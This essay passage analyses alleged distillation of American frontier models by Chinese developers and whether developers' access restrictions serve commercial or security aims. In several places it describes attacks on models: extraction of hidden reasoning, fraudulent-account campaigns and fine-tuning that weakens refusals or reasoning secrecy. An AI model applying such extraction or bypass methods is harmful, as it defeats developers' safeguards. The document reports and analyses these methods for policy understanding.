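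A rival that saves on research can charge less. The Beijing developer Moonshot AI charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that American developers were "clearly worried" by such competition. The low price isn't evidence of copying, since Moonshot might instead run its model more cheaply or accept a smaller profit.

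### Why copiers want the reasoning

Suppose a rival wants to copy a model's skill at tax questions, such as the earlier one about selling a flat. The rival's model would learn very little from the answer alone, "capital gains tax". The reasoning behind the answer might include noting that the owner rented the flat out, checking whether the sale made a profit, and separating that profit from the rent. A model trained on those steps could apply them to a question about selling shares.

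Reasoning models write out their reasoning steps, which makes them more valuable to copy than models that answer directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls copying reasoning one of the most urgent kinds of distillation.

Developers therefore hide most of their models' reasoning from customers. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it gave "competitive advantage" as one reason for hiding the model's chain of thought. Two years later, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presented the same protection as a matter of safety and national security.

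Some evidence supports the safety argument. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI trained smaller models on coding and defensive security work, and that those trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries. But the experiment fits a commercial motive equally well, because the reasoning that helps an attacker write malicious code also helps a rival sell a coding assistant.

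OpenAI's technical protection applies to customers in every country. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. If the protection works as well against real attackers, OpenAI has less need for a country rule to protect its models' reasoning, though anyone can still train on the final answers. O'Shei objects that honest customers also pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

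### Does fine-tuning help a copier?

Fine-tuning access probably does little to help a company copy a frontier model. CNAS describes four ways to use a stronger model in training a weaker one: generating examples, extracting reasoning, cleaning data and grading the weaker model's answers. All four work with ordinary prompts, and a company that pays for reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) improves a model it doesn't own.

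There are two possible exceptions. A copier could fine-tune the model on a narrow task and then collect the model's improved answers. But this would require good examples or a reliable grader, which the copier could use to train its own model directly. The copier might also use fine-tuning to make the model less likely to keep its reasoning private, much as researchers have used it to make models less likely to refuse requests. The campaigns that Anthropic and CNAS describe used neither method.

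OpenAI even allowed a form of distillation on its fine-tuning platform. Its 2025 business terms banned customers from using outputs to develop competing models, but let them use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models. OpenAI then earned money whenever the customer used the new model. Fear of copying is therefore a weak explanation for the ID check on RFT, but a better one for the same check on reasoning summaries.

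### DeepSeek and the ID requirement

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that rivalled o1 on many tests. The same month, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in late 2024. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is DeepSeek's AI 'distillation' theft?*. Experts told the newspaper that the practice was probably widespread and hard to detect.

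OpenAI introduced organization verification less than three months later. TechCrunch suggested that the check might be intended to prevent theft of OpenAI's intellectual property, and mentioned the DeepSeek investigation. The timing makes this plausible, but OpenAI mentioned only unsafe use in its own explanation.

DeepSeek responded to the suspicion during peer review of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. Its researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which contained text generated by other companies' models. The denial doesn't cover any other use DeepSeek may have made of OpenAI's outputs.

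### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI repeated its charge in a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first detailed figures, reporting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The exchanges were prompts and answers, not fine-tuning jobs.

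| Developer | Exchanges | Share of total | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 79% | Coding and tool use |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About 21% | Reasoning, tool use, coding and computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% | Reasoning, grading answers and avoiding politically sensitive topics |

Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses and request metadata. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These details make the accusations fairly credible, although Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records.

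Copying seems to have mattered much more to some of the companies than to others. CNAS claims that even if the tokens were divided among the three developers, each share would exceed the 6.4 billion that DeepSeek used for R1's supervised fine-tuning "by orders of magnitude". That is only loosely true of an equal split, and it is false if the tokens are divided in proportion to each developer's exchanges. DeepSeek, with 1% of the exchanges, would then have between 1.4 billion and 3.6 billion tokens, which is less than R1's dataset. MiniMax would have at least 118 billion.

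In July, Michael Kratsios, the top White House technology official, said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3 (Reuters, *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says*, 2026). Braden Hancock, a researcher and co-founder of Snorkel AI, thought it almost impossible to train such a strong model on Fable so quickly, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The dates support his view, since Anthropic had suspended Fable for everyone on June 12, the government lifted its controls on June 30, and Moonshot released K3 on July 16. Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers in a late stage of training, which takes far less time than building the whole model.

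In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese developers, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had originally named. The US agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

Some details in the agencies' advisory can't be right. It lists models that DeepSeek supposedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. R1 is older than all three. Moonshot's alleged sources include gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose open licence lets anyone build on it. These errors weaken the advisory as evidence about particular models, though they don't clear the companies.

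On September 30, OpenAI made its own accusation, saying it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The campaign began in the first week of July, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence for the link.

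A month later, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* described Chinese developers as a growing group of customers for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek and Moonshot "relied heavily" on Astra's outputs to train their latest models, according to the summary in Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026). Those models were Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and a DeepSeek model launched on October 17, about six weeks after Astra's release. The report cited people with direct knowledge of the matter, and no public technical evidence confirms the claim.

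The alleged copying of Astra came after Anthropic decided to tighten its safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). If the copiers moved from Claude to Astra for that reason, Anthropic protected its own model but did little to slow its rivals.

### How China and the companies responded

DeepSeek and Moonshot had not commented on the Astra report the day after it appeared, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). Moonshot had also not commented on the Fable accusation when SiliconANGLE covered it in July.

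China's Ministry of Commerce replied on behalf of the industry that the American accusations lacked evidence and ignored how soon the Chinese models had appeared after the leading American ones. It also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that "many U.S. AI companies have distilled from China's models" (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, CSET translation).

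The timing argument is somewhat persuasive for K3 and Fable, but much less so for campaigns that ran for months. On the double standard, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) confirms that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models, but the makers of those models chose to publish them. Anthropic is complaining about companies that opened false accounts for a service it refused to sell them.

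### Why a ban on copying wasn't enough

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibit customers from using their services to build competing models. These contract terms matter because the law otherwise gives developers little clear protection. OpenAI and Anthropic leave the rights in a model's answers to the customer, so a customer that trains a competing model on those answers may own the text and still be in breach of contract.

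The ban applies to American companies too, and Anthropic has enforced it against one. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's staff had been using Claude's coding tools, in breach of its terms, before the launch of GPT-5. But it offered to keep access open for safety tests and comparisons between models.

Anthropic could identify OpenAI, end its access and, if necessary, sue it in California. If a company in Beijing copied a model's skills through accounts opened under false names, Anthropic would first have to prove who was behind the accounts, and would then need a Chinese court to enforce any judgment. By then the company would have trained its own model, and closing the accounts wouldn't remove the skills from it.

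Copying is also hard to recognize from a single request. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. An ordinary business might send the same prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations. A country rule lets the developer refuse some likely copiers before such a pattern appears.

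Anthropic's location rule did little to stop the three companies Anthropic caught, which bought access through resellers with large networks of false accounts. The ownership rule could help against a Chinese developer's openly registered subsidiary in Singapore, which might otherwise buy as much access as it wanted until someone noticed how it was using the answers.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that stopping distillation is ultimately "a technical question", according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*. OpenAI looks for customers who score the model's answers, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of training data. This approach leaves harmless Chinese customers alone and can catch an American copier. But a copier can divide its requests among several companies. CNAS points out that someone who uses GPT-5.5 through OpenAI,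 Microsoft and Amazon shows each of them only part of the pattern.

### The revenue that Anthropic gave up

When Anthropic introduced its ownership rule, an executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had given up "several hundred million dollars" in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

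Anthropic's revenue was running at about $5 billion a year in August 2025. If the rule cost $200 million a year, that was 4% of its sales:

$200 million ÷ $5 billion = 4%

Anthropic has grown very quickly since then, and its prospectus figures imply revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If Chinese-owned customers would still have supplied 4%, the rule cost the company about $1.3 billion over that period. This estimate is rough because their share could have risen or fallen.

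Microsoft's sales show that demand is large. ByteDance alone was on course to spend more than $1 billion a year with Microsoft on OpenAI's models and other cloud services. Microsoft also has less to fear from copying than OpenAI does because, as CNAS explains, a cloud company doesn't depend on any one model staying ahead. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all host models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. When Microsoft sells Astra to a Chinese developer, it earns money while OpenAI faces most of the new competition. But Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it would share some of the loss.

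Anthropic may have given up less revenue than its estimates suggest. Customers it later found in breach of its rules supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and some of them were probably Chinese. If so, Anthropic kept part of the revenue it meant to give up.

### Do the rules fit a commercial motive?

OpenAI's 2025 gating partly fits the commercial explanation. It protected reasoning summaries, and it was stricter about fine-tuning o4-mini than about fine-tuning the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano. But customers who had spent $1,000 could use o3 without showing an ID, and anyone who wanted billions of tokens to copy the model would have spent that much almost immediately. By August 2025, unverified customers could get GPT-5's answers too.

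OpenAI was stricter about its image generator, which is useful for making fake photographs but does not help a rival copy reasoning.

Anthropic's ownership rule applies equally to all models, from the small, old Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Fable 5. A developer worried only about copying could have kept selling the older models to Chinese-owned companies, which would learn little from them.

Even strict gates on the best models wouldn't show whether a developer wants to protect its sales or keep its models from hostile states, since the models most worth copying are also the most dangerous to misuse. The table therefore covers customers for whom the two motives lead to different decisions. It compares how Anthropic and OpenAI treat these customers with what a developer would do if it had only the first motive, or only the second.

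| Customer | To protect sales | To keep models from hostile states | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American developer of a rival model | Refuse | Accept | Cut off OpenAI in 2025 | No country rule against it, but the terms forbid copying |
| Singapore unit of a Chinese group that trains its own models | Refuse | Refuse | Refuses | Has sold to three |
| Chinese-owned game studio in Los Angeles | Accept | Refuse | Refuses | No published rule against it |
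| Kenyan payments company with an Ethiopian owner | Accept | Accept | Refuses | No country rule against it |

Anthropic acts on both commercial and security motives. It enforced its contract against OpenAI, a rival that poses no foreign-state threat. Its country rules exclude the game studio, which won't build a rival to Claude but has a parent company that Beijing could pressure. Neither motive explains why it excludes the Kenyan company. That exclusion seems to be a side effect of applying one ownership rule to a long list of countries.

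OpenAI's choices are harder to explain as protection from competitors. It sold to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which all develop their own models, and acted against Alibaba only when it suspected distillation. Its location test, however, kept out lone programmers in Shenzhen who had no means of building a competitor. OpenAI seems to want large customers' business and to rely on monitoring to limit the risk.

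### Does giving up sales prove a security motive?

Anthropic can argue that a company interested only in money wouldn't turn down hundreds of millions of dollars. The argument has some weight because OpenAI and Google sold to customers that Anthropic refused.

The reply is that a lead over competitors can be worth more than the lost sales. If the ownership rule costs Anthropic 4% of revenue, it pays for itself once it prevents copying that would have cost more. A 4% loss is small. With sales volume unchanged, cutting Fable's output price from $50 to $48 would reduce income from output by 4%, and Moonshot already charges $15 for Kimi K3. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had acted against its "short-term interest", which is consistent with a later benefit.

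But the rule brings this benefit only if it stops copying, and the companies Anthropic caught had evaded an older rule. Most of the sales Anthropic gave up probably had nothing to do with copying. At list prices, everything the three developers took from Claude would have cost at most about $10 million, while Anthropic lost at least $100 million in revenue. Anthropic may have missed other copiers, but their copying would have to be many times larger to account for the difference. A company that wanted only to stop copying would have had good reason to look for a narrower rule.

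Anthropic may also have expected a political benefit. Amodei gave his figure in a statement about the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, where evidence of loyalty was useful. The US government is both a customer and a regulator, so a reputation for putting national security first has commercial value.

Some supporters of the restrictions would reject the distinction between business and security. Copying erodes "the economic foundation of U.S. frontier AI leadership", according to Just Security, which also warns that copied abilities could reach the Chinese military. On this view, losing a sale to a cheaper Chinese model harms national security and losing one to a cheaper American model doesn't, even though Anthropic's income would fall by the same amount. Anthropic's contract bans copying by companies from either country, and only its country rules treat them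 differently.
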